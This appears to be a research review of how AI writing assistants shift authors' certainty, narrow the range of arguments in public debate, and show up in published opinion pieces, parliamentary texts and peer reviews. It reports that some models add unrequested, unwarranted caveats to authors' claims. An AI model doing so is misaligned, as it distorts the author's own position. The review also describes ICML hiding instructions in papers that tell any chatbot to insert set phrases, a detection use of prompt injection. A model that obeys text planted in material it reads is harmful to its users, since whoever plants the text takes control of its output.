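Training may explain why models change how certain an author sounds. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that human raters reward answers that sound confident and penalize those that admit uncertainty. This fits the evidence that reward models score confident answers higher, but no one has shown that this preference causes the changes in rewriting. Belem and colleagues tested another possible cause, that models add certainty to scientific claims they agree with, and found no meaningful link between agreement and added certainty.

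Some newer models make authors sound less certain. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 77 paragraphs from computer science papers published before ChatGPT and asked 12 models to revise them to withstand peer review. OpenAI's models from GPT-5.5 onwards added clearly more qualifications that had no basis in the paragraph. GPT-6 Astra weakened or narrowed 38% of the claims and explicitly retracted another 8%. Claude Opus 5.5 weakened or narrowed 12% and retracted almost none.

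None of the 12 models added such qualifications when the researchers asked only for polishing, but GPT-6 Astra added many when asked to make a paragraph scientifically accurate, and more when asked to address a reviewer's likely concerns. These results are compatible with those of Belem and colleagues, because counting added qualifications would miss any hedges a model removed while polishing.

The same letter could become more or less certain depending on what its author asked for. An assistant asked to "make this read better" might remove "I think", while one asked to "make sure nobody can pick holes in this" might add several sentences about what the evidence doesn't prove. Recent OpenAI models are more likely than earlier ones to add such caveats in response to the second request. The UK study used models from 2025, so its finding that AI makes people sound more confident may not hold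 for every assistant people use now.

### When is the added confidence justified?

A writer can sound surer than they are, and can also be surer than the evidence allows. Belem and colleagues distinguish the certainty a text expresses from the truth of its claims and from calibration, which is how well someone's confidence matches how often they are right.

Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers with what the writers had said about themselves, including how confident they were. Overall, AI made readers' impressions less accurate. This weighs against the defence that confident AI text helps hesitant people express convictions they already hold, though AI may have portrayed some shy writers more faithfully.

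Making a text less confident can also improve it. Two PhD students checked 58 of the claims in GPT-6 Astra's rewrites against the full papers. They agreed that 28 of its changes were warranted and 10 were unnecessary. Whenever both thought the authors had overstated a claim or the results contradicted it, they also thought the model was right to change it.

The added qualifications were less useful. The students examined 60 of them, mostly from GPT-6 Astra, and agreed that 36 gave a careful reader no new information. In a separate test, four readers rated how certain the authors sounded at 3.4 out of 5 in the heavily qualified versions, compared with 4.4 in the others. They also found the qualified versions harder to read, but AI reviewers gave those versions higher scores. Someone who writes with one model and checks the result with another could therefore end up with more and more caveats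 that people don't want.

Moral claims are harder to check than scientific ones, because data alone can't settle whether the state should ever execute anyone. But most moral arguments also depend on facts. The woman writing to her newspaper may be sure that execution is wrong and have no idea whether it deters crime. If an assistant adds "demonstrably" to her sentence about deterrence, she needs evidence for it. If it changes "never" to "reconsider", it hides her conviction. Her "I don't think" might express doubt or just politeness, and the assistant can't tell which unless she says so.

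## Do different authors end up making the same arguments?

An AI assistant could narrow a public debate without changing which side any author takes. Suppose a hundred people oppose the death penalty for different reasons and ask an assistant to help them write to a newspaper, and eighty of the finished letters argue that executions don't deter crime. The newspaper's readers would see fewer reasons than the writers had. Researchers call this loss of variety homogenization.

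The effect is very large when models write whole essays, but it was much smaller in experiments where people did much of the writing and a model helped.

### An early experiment with two kinds of model

Padmakumar and He (2023) ran one of the first controlled tests in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* They hired 38 experienced writers and copy-editors, who wrote 300 essays on ten questions from a New York Times series for students. Some questions were moral, such as whether it is selfish to pursue risky sports. The writers wrote a third of the essays alone, a third with GPT-3 (a base model) and a third with InstructGPT (which had been through post-training). When a writer pressed the tab key, the model offered five continuations, which the writer could accept, edit or reject.

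Only InstructGPT made the essays more alike. The researchers had another model summarise each essay as a list of key points, then measured how much the lists for the same question overlapped in wording, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.154 for people writing alone, 0.158 with GPT-3 and 0.166 with InstructGPT. They also grouped similar key points and counted the groups. At one setting of the grouping rule, every 100 key points formed 94 groups when people wrote alone, 93 with GPT-3 and 88 with InstructGPT.

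Writers accepted about 70% of either model's suggestions, which made up roughly a third of their text, so heavier use of InstructGPT can't explain the difference. But InstructGPT's five continuations resembled one another more than GPT-3's did. This suggests that post-training removed some of the variety, although the two models may have differed in other ways.

Padmakumar and He traced the repetition to text that came directly from InstructGPT. The phrases people typed themselves were as varied as those of people writing alone. *Reactive Writers* reports a less reassuring result, that suggested topics turned up even in sentences people had typed themselves. Both results can be true, since a count of repeated phrases would miss a borrowed idea expressed in new words. Such a count can also exaggerate the problem, because many of the phrases that recurred in the InstructGPT essays, such as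 "keep up with the news", only restated the question.

### Essays that models wrote alone

Kim and colleagues compared far more essays, but their AI essays were written without human help. Their human essays were 1,039 responses to 195 questions in Room for Debate, a former New York Times feature, and 448 longer replies from 61 Boston Review forums. In both, editors had asked several people to respond to the same question or essay. Models from five companies wrote 23,381 essays on the same subjects.

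The researchers used a Gemini model to extract each essay's main argument and its sub-arguments, which are the claims and evidence that support it. They used the same model to label which arguments substantially overlapped. In a check on 100 pairs of main arguments, the model's overlap labels matched those of each of two human annotators 93% of the time.

Their main measure is the unique rate, the share of arguments in a group that no other essay in the group substantially repeats. This share depends on the size of the group, because an argument has more chances to find a match among fifty essays than among five. To compare groups fairly, the researchers calculated the rate expected in samples of equal size. If a group contains n arguments, and one of them has d matches, the chance that it is unique in a random sample of m arguments that includes it is

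C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The unique rate is the average of this chance over all the arguments in the group.

Suppose two of five essays on the death penalty argue from deterrence, two from wrongful convictions and one from mercy. If we compare all five, only the argument from mercy is unique, so the rate is 20%. If we compare three at a time, the argument from mercy is still always unique. Each of the other essays can be grouped with two of the remaining four in six ways, and three of those leave out the essay with the same argument, so it is unique half the time. Comparing the same essays in threes therefore triples the rate to (1 + 4 × ½) / 5, or 60%.

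The table compares people to models that received only the question. The sub-argument rows cover 16 New York Times debates and 16 Boston Review forums in which several essays shared a main argument.

| | Unique rate, people | Unique rate, models |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, New York Times | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, Boston Review | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Sub-arguments, New York Times | 41.0% | 9.1% |
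| Sub-arguments, Boston Review | 42.2% | 16.3% |

The rate can be near zero even when the essays make different arguments. If two models argued for something and three argued against it, every argument would have a match and the rate would be 0%. In some debates, though, all five models agreed. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, each one argued for keeping basic hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made that argument. Others wrote about religious purification, advertising that exploits social anxiety, and how hygiene standards differ between cultures.

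The supporting reasons differed in kind as well as number. People tended to mention particular cases and measures, such as Hurricane Sandy or bicycle lanes physically separated from traffic. The models more often wrote that "research indicates" something, or suggested safeguards few readers would oppose. General reasons like these fit many essays, which may be part of why they recur.

### Asking for variety, or telling the model what the author thinks

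Someone who wants a less predictable essay can ask for several different ones. Kim and colleagues told each model to write a set of essays that varied as widely as possible in their claims, support and structure. The unique rate for main arguments within a model's set ranged from 45% for GPT to 82% for Gemini. With this prompt, some models repeated themselves less than people repeated one another.

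We can infer little from this result about what happens when many people make the same request. The model wrote each set in one go, so it could avoid repeating an argument within the set. But if a hundred authors each ask for five different arguments, they may all get much the same five.

Even when asked for variety, the models missed many of the arguments people had made. A typical model's set of essays covered 50% to 55% of the distinct human main arguments, and the five models together covered 73.9%. Together they covered 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that one person had made. The models' essays also still took a strong stance less often than people's did. On yes-or-no questions, 66.4% took one, barely more than when the models were given only the question.

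Between 40% and 52% of each model's varied arguments matched nothing the human writers had said, though other people might still make those arguments. In a debate about salt shakers on restaurant tables, three of the five models wanted to remove them so that people would eat less salt. None of the six human writers argued this, but a person could easily think of it, and six writers are too few to represent everything people think about the subject.

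Another test was closer to how an author might use an assistant. Each model received a human writer's main argument, an anonymised biography and a description of the writer's tone, then wrote an essay from that person's point of view. When one model wrote for different people who shared a main argument, the unique rate for its sub-arguments averaged 18.4%, compared with 41.0% for the people themselves. The extra information helped the models only slightly in finding the reasons people had given. Depending on the model, the essays contained 44% to 47% of those reasons, compared with 37% to 44% when the model received only the question.

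That is not very surprising, since a model has no information about the sermon that led an author to oppose executions unless she mentions it. Authors who want to keep their own reasons have to give the model those reasons along with their conclusion.

### Does the gap carry over to people who write with AI?

The difference between 65.3% and 3.4% is probably larger than the difference that writing assistants make to real authors.

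The human baseline is unusually varied because editors have little reason to invite five people who will say the same thing, and can pick a doctor, a historian and a priest. Letters from ordinary readers would overlap more. The human rate also applies only to samples of at most five essays. It falls to about 62% when all the writers in each debate are included, and would fall much further if hundreds of people had answered each question.

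The figure for models leaves out some of their variety. Each model wrote as many essays on a question as there were human writers, but the researchers kept only one representative main argument per model. The 3.4% therefore compares the typical answers of five models with the individual answers of five or so people. Some users would receive a model's less typical answers, and drawing one essay at random from each model would probably give a higher rate. But authors who all use the same assistant might write essays more alike than those from five companies' models.

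The results for sub-arguments also depend heavily on what counts as a match. The main figures count pairs with "strong overlap" as matches, though these can differ in important details. When Kim and colleagues counted only equivalent sub-arguments as matches, the unique rates in the New York Times debates rose to 94.9% for people and 60.6% for models. By this stricter count, models still repeat sub-arguments far more often than people do, but most of their sub-arguments are unique.

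In the six most recent Boston Review forums, 84.0% of the human main arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models'. These forums were published after the training cutoffs of some of the models, which makes memorization of the original debates a less likely explanation for the gap.

The most important difference is that real authors bring their own ideas. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) studied 247 people who wrote short argumentative and creative essays, some alone and some with GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6. The assistant commented on the draft in messages of up to 50 words and answered questions. On a measure where higher numbers mean more similar ideas, people writing alone scored 0.735 and people with one assistant scored 0.748, a small increase that is only just statistically reliable. Two assistants with different roles produced no detectable rise. The single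 assistant mostly gave advice, so ideas can converge a little even when the model isn't inserting text into the essay.

These scores and the unique rate are on different scales, but together with the modest effect that Padmakumar and He found, the scores suggest that people preserve much of the variety when they do much of the writing. The generated essays may be a better guide to what happens when an author signs a complete AI draft. In the UK study of political paragraphs, writers usually left the AI version unchanged. Padmakumar and He released their essays with a record of whether a person or the AI wrote each character, so researchers could calculate the unique rate for texts with different amounts of AI writing.

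### Indian and American writers

Writers can also converge on the habits of one group. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. They wrote in English about their favourite food, festival and public figure, and also wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks off. Some, chosen at random, got autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o, which had no instruction to favour either culture.

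The AI suggestions raised the average similarity between Indian and American texts from 0.48 to 0.54, and texts from the same country also became more similar to one another. A program trained to guess the writer's country was right for 90.6% of texts written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it. For the emails, which had no festivals or dishes to reveal the writer's country, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

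Indian writers seem to have moved further than American ones. Using AI brought the Indians' texts closer to what Americans wrote unaided, and this shift was larger than the reverse. Both shifts were small, and heavier use may explain part of the difference, since Indians took 53% of their text from the assistant and Americans took 42%. The finding about direction is also less certain than it looks, because the statistical tests treated thousands of pairs of texts as independent although they came from only 118 people.

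GPT-4o's first suggestion for a food was always pizza or sushi, and its first suggestion for a festival was always Christmas. Most people ignored these suggestions and wrote about what they liked, but the assistant still affected how they described it. Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI often described religious worship. With AI, they wrote more about sweets, presents and family gatherings, details that would fit holidays almost anywhere.

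None of these tasks asked for a moral argument, but many moral arguments from tradition rest on religious practice and family custom. GPT-4 also cut appeals to tradition when it rewrote Indian and American comments about same-sex marriage. A writer who lets an assistant describe a rite as a family party may lose part of the reason the rite matters to them.

### Similar style, similar reasons and similar conclusions

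Essays can resemble one another in style, in their reasons or in their conclusions, and one kind of similarity doesn't guarantee the others.

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when three models polished Reddit stories and scientific abstracts written before ChatGPT. The clearest change was in style. The complexity of the writing usually varied less across texts after polishing, with reported reductions in variation of 21% to 50%. Most texts kept nearly the same content according to an embedding model, although such a model might not register a change from "never" to "reconsider".

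A uniform style can hide differences in values even if the claims remain. The same researchers trained programs to infer authors' moral values and political party from their texts. The programs did worse on the polished versions and more often misclassified Republicans as Democrats. Human readers may also form more similar impressions of different writers, since the UK writers differed less in how confident they seemed when they used AI.

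Organisation can also become more uniform. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini rewrite 1,375 student essays about car-free cities and the US Electoral College. It rewrote each essay three times, following a different instruction each time, and GPT-5 scored the results. Rewriting removed 68% to 78% of the variation in how well the essays' paragraphs connected. When the instruction was simply to improve the essay, the weakest third rose from an average of 2.1 out of 5 to 4.1, and the best third rose from 3.5 to 4.1.

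The instruction given to the model strongly affected how much the essays varied in depth of argument, which GPT-5 scored by how many steps of reasoning linked claims to evidence. Asking the model to improve the essay, or to rewrite it in its own way, roughly halved this variation, while asking it to strengthen the argument and add counterarguments nearly doubled it. Inoshita and colleagues conclude that homogenization depends on how people use AI and is not built into the technology.

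However, their scores can't show whether the students' arguments became more varied. Two essays can both score 3 for depth and argue for opposite positions. Asking for counterarguments raised the average score for considering several viewpoints from 1.6 to 3.4, but the model could have added the same objection to every essay on the Electoral College. Each student would then have considered more views even though the class as a whole considered fewer. The students also had no chance to reject any changes.

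The debate essays provide better evidence about reasons. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of essays that took strong stances in 26 yes-or-no debates. The AI essays came from models that had been asked for variety. Two AI essays on the same side shared 60% to 66% of their sub-arguments, compared with 35% to 41% for two human essays. Two AI essays on opposite sides still shared 12.7%, about twice the human figure of 6.5%. So two people who disagree about the death penalty and write with AI might publish letters with opposite conclusions that draw on the same small set of reasons.

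It is harder to tell how far conclusions converge, because the figures are averages over many debates. When the models had only a yes-or-no question, 56.1% of their essays supported the proposition and 34.5% opposed it, while people were more evenly split, at 49.7% and 43.1%. But if every model supported the same half of the propositions and opposed the other half, the overall split would be even, although the models would agree in every debate. The heavy overlap in main arguments suggests that something like this happened at least some of the time.

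### When is convergence a loss?

An assistant seems most likely to leave out the moral considerations that occur to few people. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' verdicts and explanations with those of people on 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they have behaved badly. The ten most common values in the models' explanations, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6% of all the values there, compared with 35.2% for the ten most common in people's explanations. Nine values were on both lists, so the models' explanations mostly relied on values that people also cite, but they neglected many of the other values people raised.

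The gap was smaller for any single dilemma. On a scale from 0 (every explanation appeals to one value) to 1 (all values appear equally often), people averaged 0.57 and the models 0.46. The gap was widest where people disagreed most about who was in the wrong. In those cases, even the models that best matched people often kept giving the same verdict, usually that the behaviour was acceptable. People probably want help most with dilemmas like these. The models were giving their own judgements, though. An author who tells an assistant which values matter to her may get a text that reflects those values.

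In their review, Sourati and colleagues argue for variety on practical grounds, citing Hong and Page's work on how differences between people help groups solve problems. That argument is easiest to accept when the group can recognise a good solution once somebody proposes it. People who disagree about mercy may never agree on which answer is best, so more variety won't necessarily bring them closer to an answer.

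Variety in moral debate is valuable for two other reasons. If everyone who opposes the death penalty relies on the claim that it doesn't deter crime, a single convincing study showing that it does could undermine their whole case. Arguments from mercy or wrongful convictions would be unaffected. Agreement is also better evidence when people reach it separately. Fifty letters with the same argument might persuade a reader that fifty people had thought the matter through and found that argument the strongest. If the writers all got it from one assistant, the letters give the reader much less reason to believe the argument is the strongest.

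On the other hand, it's good for some arguments to disappear. If an assistant stops a hundred people from writing that Muslims condone terrorism, the debate becomes less varied but better. Agreement on a moral conclusion can also be good, and few people would want more variety on whether slavery is wrong. More uniform writing may even help unusual ideas. A student whose paragraphs don't connect may have a reason nobody else has thought of, and readers are more likely to notice it if an assistant makes the essay easier to follow.

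This defence works only if assistants remove arguments for being bad, and the evidence suggests that they also remove rare ones. In a debate about overcrowded national parks, one human writer proposed higher entrance fees, which would reduce crowds and pay for overdue repairs. None of the five models suggested this, even when asked for variety. The proposal is a serious one, though people can reasonably object that higher fees would keep out poorer visitors.

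AI judges are not much help in telling poor arguments from unusual ones. Kim and colleagues tested six automatic evaluators, including reward models, and all six tended to favour essays whose main argument also appeared in other essays. The preference was weakest, and not always statistically reliable, in a model trained to judge creative writing. Some arguments may be common because they are good, and the researchers did not assess quality separately. But an author who asks an AI which of her arguments is strongest may be steered towards the one others are already making.

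She might be right to take that advice. In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, one assistant raised the quality of people's essays by about a third of a point on a five-point scale, and their ideas became slightly more alike. An AI model scored the essays, but its ratings agreed fairly well with human raters'. Authors have little reason to turn the help down, because each gets the full benefit of a better essay while almost all the harm from a narrower debate falls on other people. And someone who reads only her own letter can't see that the others make the same case.

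## Do these changes appear in what people really publish?

How much these experiments matter for public debate depends on how many published texts AI has helped write. Authors rarely disclose its use, so researchers and journalists have run published texts through AI detectors, usually Pangram. Their counts suggest that AI helped write only a minority of signed opinion, but that the share is growing quickly and is already large in some parliaments and in scientific peer review.

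### Newspapers and parliaments

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) tested 44,803 opinion pieces from the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal with the AI-text detector Pangram. The detector classed 0.1% of the pieces from 2022 and 3.4% of those from 2025 as partly or wholly AI-generated. In the summer of 2025 the figure was 4.6%, compared with 0.7% for news articles in the same papers. Most of the flagged authors were occasional contributors, such as politicians, executives and scientists. The rate for veteran columnists was below 0.5%.

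A year later, Semafor's *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* (2026) looked at a month of guest columns in the same three papers. Pangram labelled 10 of the 310 columns as at least 80% AI and found some AI text in another 40, a total of 16%. Some of the increase since 2025 comes from leaving out the regular columnists, who hardly use AI.

Readers would seldom have known that AI was used. Russell and colleagues manually checked 200 flagged news articles from different newspapers and found that only seven disclosed the use of AI. They say its use in opinion pieces is almost never disclosed either, but their count covers only the news articles.

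The Economist ran parliamentary speeches through Pangram in September 2026. According to Jutarnji list's *Ovo su političari kojima umjetna inteligencija piše govore* (2026), a Croatian version of the article, AI had helped write about one in ten words spoken in British parliamentary debates. Ritchie and Baxter (2026), in *MPs split on whether AI should be used in House of Commons*, give a figure of up to 20% for Canada, where some MPs flatly denied using AI for their statements.

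Smith (2026), in *MPs increasingly relying on digital asbestos*, doubts the Canadian figure, partly because MPs there so often recite talking points from their leaders' offices and speeches written by civil servants. Such formulaic prose might confuse a detector. The practice also makes it harder to assume that MPs would use their own words without AI, since an MP who reads out an AI speech may otherwise have read out one written by someone else.

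*If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Lies* (Allen, 2026) used Pangram, an AI-text detector, to test 600 extracts from debates in the Senedd, the Welsh parliament. Pangram flagged none of the 300 from before ChatGPT and 43 of the 300 from afterwards. It flagged 1% of the extracts from 2024–25 and 27% of those from after the 2026 election.

For *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026) built their own detector. It classed 2.1% of British written statements from early 2026 and 6.5% of Swedish parliamentary motions from the 2025–26 session as AI-generated. The shares with at least one paragraph that looked AI-generated were higher, at 15.5% in Britain and 9.4% in Sweden. The researchers also searched all 17,774 documents for the names of chatbots and similar terms, and found no disclosures of AI use.

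### Public comments and academic papers

There is less evidence about the comments people send to governments on proposed rules. Campaigns have long submitted the same letter under thousands of names, and software can group the copies. *DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark built from comments to US federal agencies, notes that campaigns increasingly vary the wording, sometimes with AI, so that the software misses the match. It treats detecting AI rewrites as an unsolved problem. An official who reads a hundred such letters may think that a hundred people each expressed a view in their own words, when one campaign wrote them all.

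Academic writing is better documented. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that up to 22% of computer science papers showed signs of AI modification by late 2024, and reports that authors rarely acknowledged it. It also analyzes all 14,262 papers published between 1982 and 2026 at CHI, a conference on how people use computers. Their vocabulary became more varied, the opposite of what we would expect if AI had made the papers more alike. Papers began to share more phrases in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, but the overlap had returned to its usual level by 2026.

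The uniform style found in the experiments did not show up clearly in this published work. The study measured only wording, not arguments.

### How detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable a text is. A language model usually picks likely tokens, so a text in which nearly every word is a likely one looks AI-generated. Others learn from examples of human and AI writing. The one that Suvanto and colleagues built gives a weight to each word and each pair of neighbouring words, and adds them up:

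s = α + Σ wᵢfᵢ

Here fᵢ is how often word or pair i appears in the text, wᵢ is its weight, and α is a constant. If s is zero or more, the detector classifies the text as AI-generated. Each weight starts at (c₁ − c₀) / (c₁ + c₀), where c₁ and c₀ are the word or pair's counts in the AI and human examples. A word or pair that appears 90 times in the AI examples and 10 times in the human ones would start at 0.8. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes. Long texts are easier to classify because they contain more of these words and pairs.

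A single phrase is a much weaker clue. PoliticsHome counted "I rise to speak", which ChatGPT supposedly uses often, 601 times in about eight months of British parliamentary debates, compared with 131 in the same months of 2024. But the count for those months of 2023 was 227, so it can nearly halve for reasons unrelated to AI. Words associated with AI also go out of fashion. In the CHI papers, they peaked around 2024 and then became less common.

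A third method estimates the AI share of a whole collection without classifying any one document. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) compared peer reviews from four AI conferences with reference texts by experts and by AI, to find which mixture of the two fitted the reviews best. It estimated that AI had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in the reviews. The method avoids falsely accusing individuals, but it can't connect AI use to what a particular author claimed.

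### What detection errors do to the figures

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human texts that it wrongly classes as AI. Even a low rate can distort the estimate when few texts are AI-written. Suppose a detector flags 3.4% of opinion pieces, catches every AI text, and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. The true share of AI texts would be about 2.4%, and more than a quarter of the flagged pieces would be human-written.

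Nearly all texts from before ChatGPT were written by humans, so they can be used to estimate how often detectors wrongly flag human writing. Pangram flagged 5 of the 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, or 0.1%. At that rate, false positives could explain the whole figure for 2022 but almost none of the 3.4% for 2025. The British paragraph figures need a bigger correction, because Suvanto and colleagues' detector flagged 2.35% of statements from 2021. The 15.5% for 2026 is probably nearer 13%, if the detector still wrongly flags human writing at the same rate.

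AI detectors may wrongly flag more human writing now than they did in 2021, because people may have started to sound more like chatbots. Kosch and colleagues cite evidence that words typical of AI have become more common in spontaneous speech. Most of the figures also depend on one detector, Pangram, and some of its developers are among Russell's co-authors. But a second detector, GPTZero, agreed with Pangram on 88% of a test set of news articles, so the newspaper results don't seem to be a quirk of one program.

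Lightly edited text is harder to classify because a person may have chosen the argument while AI chose many of the words. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), as described by Kim, Deng and colleagues in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026), reports a test of five detectors on 50,156 reviews. The detectors often classified human-written reviews that AI had polished as AI-written. In Russell and colleagues' study, 86.5% of the flagged opinion pieces from the summer of 2025 were labelled as mixtures of human and AI text, which doesn't show whether AI fixed the commas or supplied the main argument.

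Detectors based on wording also miss ideas that authors borrow from an assistant and put into their own words. *IdeaLens* (2026) is an attempt to detect AI-generated ideas directly.

Reducing false accusations usually means missing more AI use. ICML, a large machine learning conference, banned some of its 2026 reviewers from using AI and hid instructions in the papers they received. The instructions told any chatbot given the paper to include two particular phrases in its answer. The chance of any false match in about 53,000 reviews was roughly 1 in 10,000. This method flagged about 1.5% of the reviews, but in an anonymous survey that excluded the flagged reviewers, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using AI.

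### Different standards in peer review

The reviews for another machine learning conference, ICLR 2026, are the best evidence of how AI affects real judgements. Reviewers score a paper and explain its strengths and weaknesses, and the organisers use the reviews to decide what to publish. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025), written for the company that makes Pangram, reports that 15,899 reviews were wholly AI-generated and that more than half involved AI in some way.

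Abdulhai and colleagues, who ran the essay experiments described earlier, also studied reviews of about 9,000 papers that had each received one human and one AI-generated review. Because both reviews were of the same paper, differences in the papers' quality can't explain differences between the human and AI reviews. They used GPT-4o to label the strengths and weaknesses that each review mentioned.

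| What the review discussed | Which reviews mentioned it more often |
|---|---|
| Clarity, as a strength | Human, by 32% |
| Clarity, as a weakness | Human, by 58% |
| Relevance of the research | Human, by 32% |
| Reproducibility | AI, by 136% |
| Scalability | AI, by 84% |

These are relative differences. About 17% of the human reviews praised a paper's clarity, so probably 12% or 13% of the AI reviews did. The papers were all about language models, and reviewers in other fields may use AI differently.

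The AI reviews also gave higher scores. The averages in Abdulhai and colleagues' results are 4.43 and 4.13, a gap of 0.3, although they write in their summary that the gap was a full point.

Choosing between clarity and reproducibility means deciding what makes research good. It resembles the change from mercy to equal treatment in the death penalty letter, except that here the writer is a reviewer whom the conference picked for their professional judgement. Under the rules that ICLR (2025) restated, reviewers had to disclose any use of AI and were responsible for what it produced. Senior colleagues could also see their names, which gave reviewers a reason to be careful.

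If a fifth of reviews lean the same way, a conference's standards can change without anyone deciding to change them, though more attention to reproducibility may well improve science.

### Are reviewers who delegate different to begin with?

Reviewers of the same paper can still differ from each other. Those who are short of time or don't know the subject well may be more likely to hand the review to AI, and they might have given a generous score and said little about the paper's importance even without it.

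Emi argues that reviewers must be letting AI form their opinions as well as express them, because scores would not rise with AI involvement if reviewers used it only to express their own. This follows only if the reviewers who use AI would otherwise have given the same scores as everyone else.

Results from ICML suggest that reviewers' habits and preferences matter. Among reviewers under the ban, Pangram classed 59% of reviews as human-written for those who had asked for the ban, and 47% for those who had been willing to work under either rule.

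Kim, Deng and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly switching 10% of eligible papers to the ban. The remaining papers could have a more permissive rule, which let reviewers use AI to understand a paper and polish a review but not to judge the work. The average score was 3.31 under the ban and 3.32 otherwise, and acceptance rates were almost identical.

This is reassuring about limited help, but it is weaker evidence about reviewers who delegate the whole job. The ban raised the share of human-written reviews from about 37% to 59%, or 22 more in every 100. On ICML's six-point scale, the gap at ICLR would be about 0.15 points. If AI had raised those 22 scores by that much, the overall average would have risen by only about 0.03 points, which even an experiment of this size could easily miss.

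ICLR could learn more by comparing each reviewer's AI-generated reviews with reviews the same person wrote for earlier conferences. If people who used to discuss clarity stopped once AI wrote their reviews, it would be much less likely that AI-generated reviews omit clarity because of the type of reviewer who uses AI.

### What would show that published moral positions have moved?

These counts show that AI helped write some of the texts, but not that people now publish different moral positions because of it. The study of Reddit comments described earlier comes closer to showing that, but it can't separate AI's effect from other changes over the same years. Abdulhai and colleagues write that the effects of AI text on politics and culture are not yet clear.

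Suppose newspapers print more letters about deterrence and fewer about mercy than they did in 2021. A new study of deterrence could have caused that, or editors could have started to prefer letters with statistics. AI might also have helped people who find writing difficult get published for the first time, which would change the mix of published views without changing any author's position. Simple before-and-after comparisons can also mislead because a trend may predate AI. The prose in the CHI papers, for example, had begun to get denser before ChatGPT was available.

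A real effect could also be too small to see in an average. If AI helped with 16% of letters and moved each of those by 10 points on a 100-point scale, the average would move by 1.6 points, and one widely reported execution might move it more than that.

A newspaper could run a better test. It would ask everyone who wants to submit a letter about a moral issue to state their position and main reason privately, then offer an AI assistant to a random half of them. Researchers would compare the letters from the two halves, including letters from people who ignored the offer and letters the editors rejected. Some people in the other half would use their own chatbots, as reviewers did at ICML, so the result would understate the effect. Researchers would also compare each letter with its writer's private statement to see whether it had moved away from what the writer believed, then survey the writers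 again some months later to see whether their beliefs had shifted to match their letters.

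## Who answers for a moral claim that AI helped to write?

Readers who object to a letter about the death penalty reply to the person who signed it, even if an AI assistant chose the words. Her signature normally implies that she believes the letter's claims, can give reasons for them, and accepts the blame if they are false or do harm. She takes on the blame by publishing, but whether she believes the claims depends on how carefully she has read the letter. Her ability to give reasons is the least certain of the three, because the assistant may have supplied arguments she has never had to defend.

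*Determining Accountability in AI-Assisted Scholarship* (O'Driscoll and McGreal, 2026) draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who divided speaking into three roles. The animator utters the words, the author composes them, and the principal is the person whose position they express and who has to answer for them. In conversation, one person usually fills all three roles. When a lawyer reads a client's statement to the press, the lawyer is the animator and may also be the author, but the client is the principal.

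In everyday English, "author" can mean either the person who composes a text or the person who stands behind it. To avoid this ambiguity, O'Driscoll and McGreal call the first the designer and the second the principal. They argue that AI can do much of the designing, while the person who decides what to keep and stand behind remains the principal. Somebody has to be available to explain a claim, supply the evidence and take responsibility if it is wrong.

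This works if people decide what to say before anyone looks for the words. O'Driscoll and McGreal admit that writing is messier, since people often find out what they think by writing it down. The assistant that changed "never" to "reconsider" was only supposed to be designing the wording, but it changed the position. Someone who writes by reacting to suggestions may not have a settled position until the text is nearly finished. In both cases the writer is still the principal, but she may be answering for a view she got from the wording.

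### Speechwriters, ghostwriters and editors

People have long signed or spoken words that others wrote. A politician who delivers a cruel line is still to blame if a speechwriter wrote it, and so is someone who sends a cruel letter that ChatGPT wrote.

Audience expectations weaken the comparison with speechwriting. Most people know that prime ministers have speechwriters, so they treat a speech more as a statement of policy than as a sample of the speaker's prose, whereas readers of a letters page expect to hear from the person named. A speechwriter also usually works for one politician at a time, gets to know that person's views, and can object to a line or resign over it. An AI assistant may give the same argument to thousands of people who each present it as their own.

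Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) note in *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* that ghostwriting is common in political speeches and autobiographies but counts as unethical in science, where journals responded with formal criteria for authorship. The criteria for medical journals require an author to contribute to the research, draft or critically revise the text, approve it and take responsibility for it, so someone who only approved a finished draft would not qualify. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy* (2025) reports some moderates' view that scientific teams already delegate writing routinely, so objecting only when AI does it may reflect a double standard. But a scientist who leaves the writing to a colleague can put that colleague's name on the paper.

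When someone asks AI to improve a finished draft, its role is closest to an editor's. Editors also change what a text claims, and O'Driscoll and McGreal argue that they then share responsibility for it. In 2025 the BBC, on legal advice, cut a line from a recorded lecture by the historian Rutger Bregman. Bregman alone answered for the live lecture, but the BBC shared responsibility for the version it broadcast. An AI editor can't share responsibility in this way. Its developer perhaps could, especially if the company had secretly instructed the AI to favour one side, but the author would still have to answer to readers.

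### Can someone hand over a moral view?

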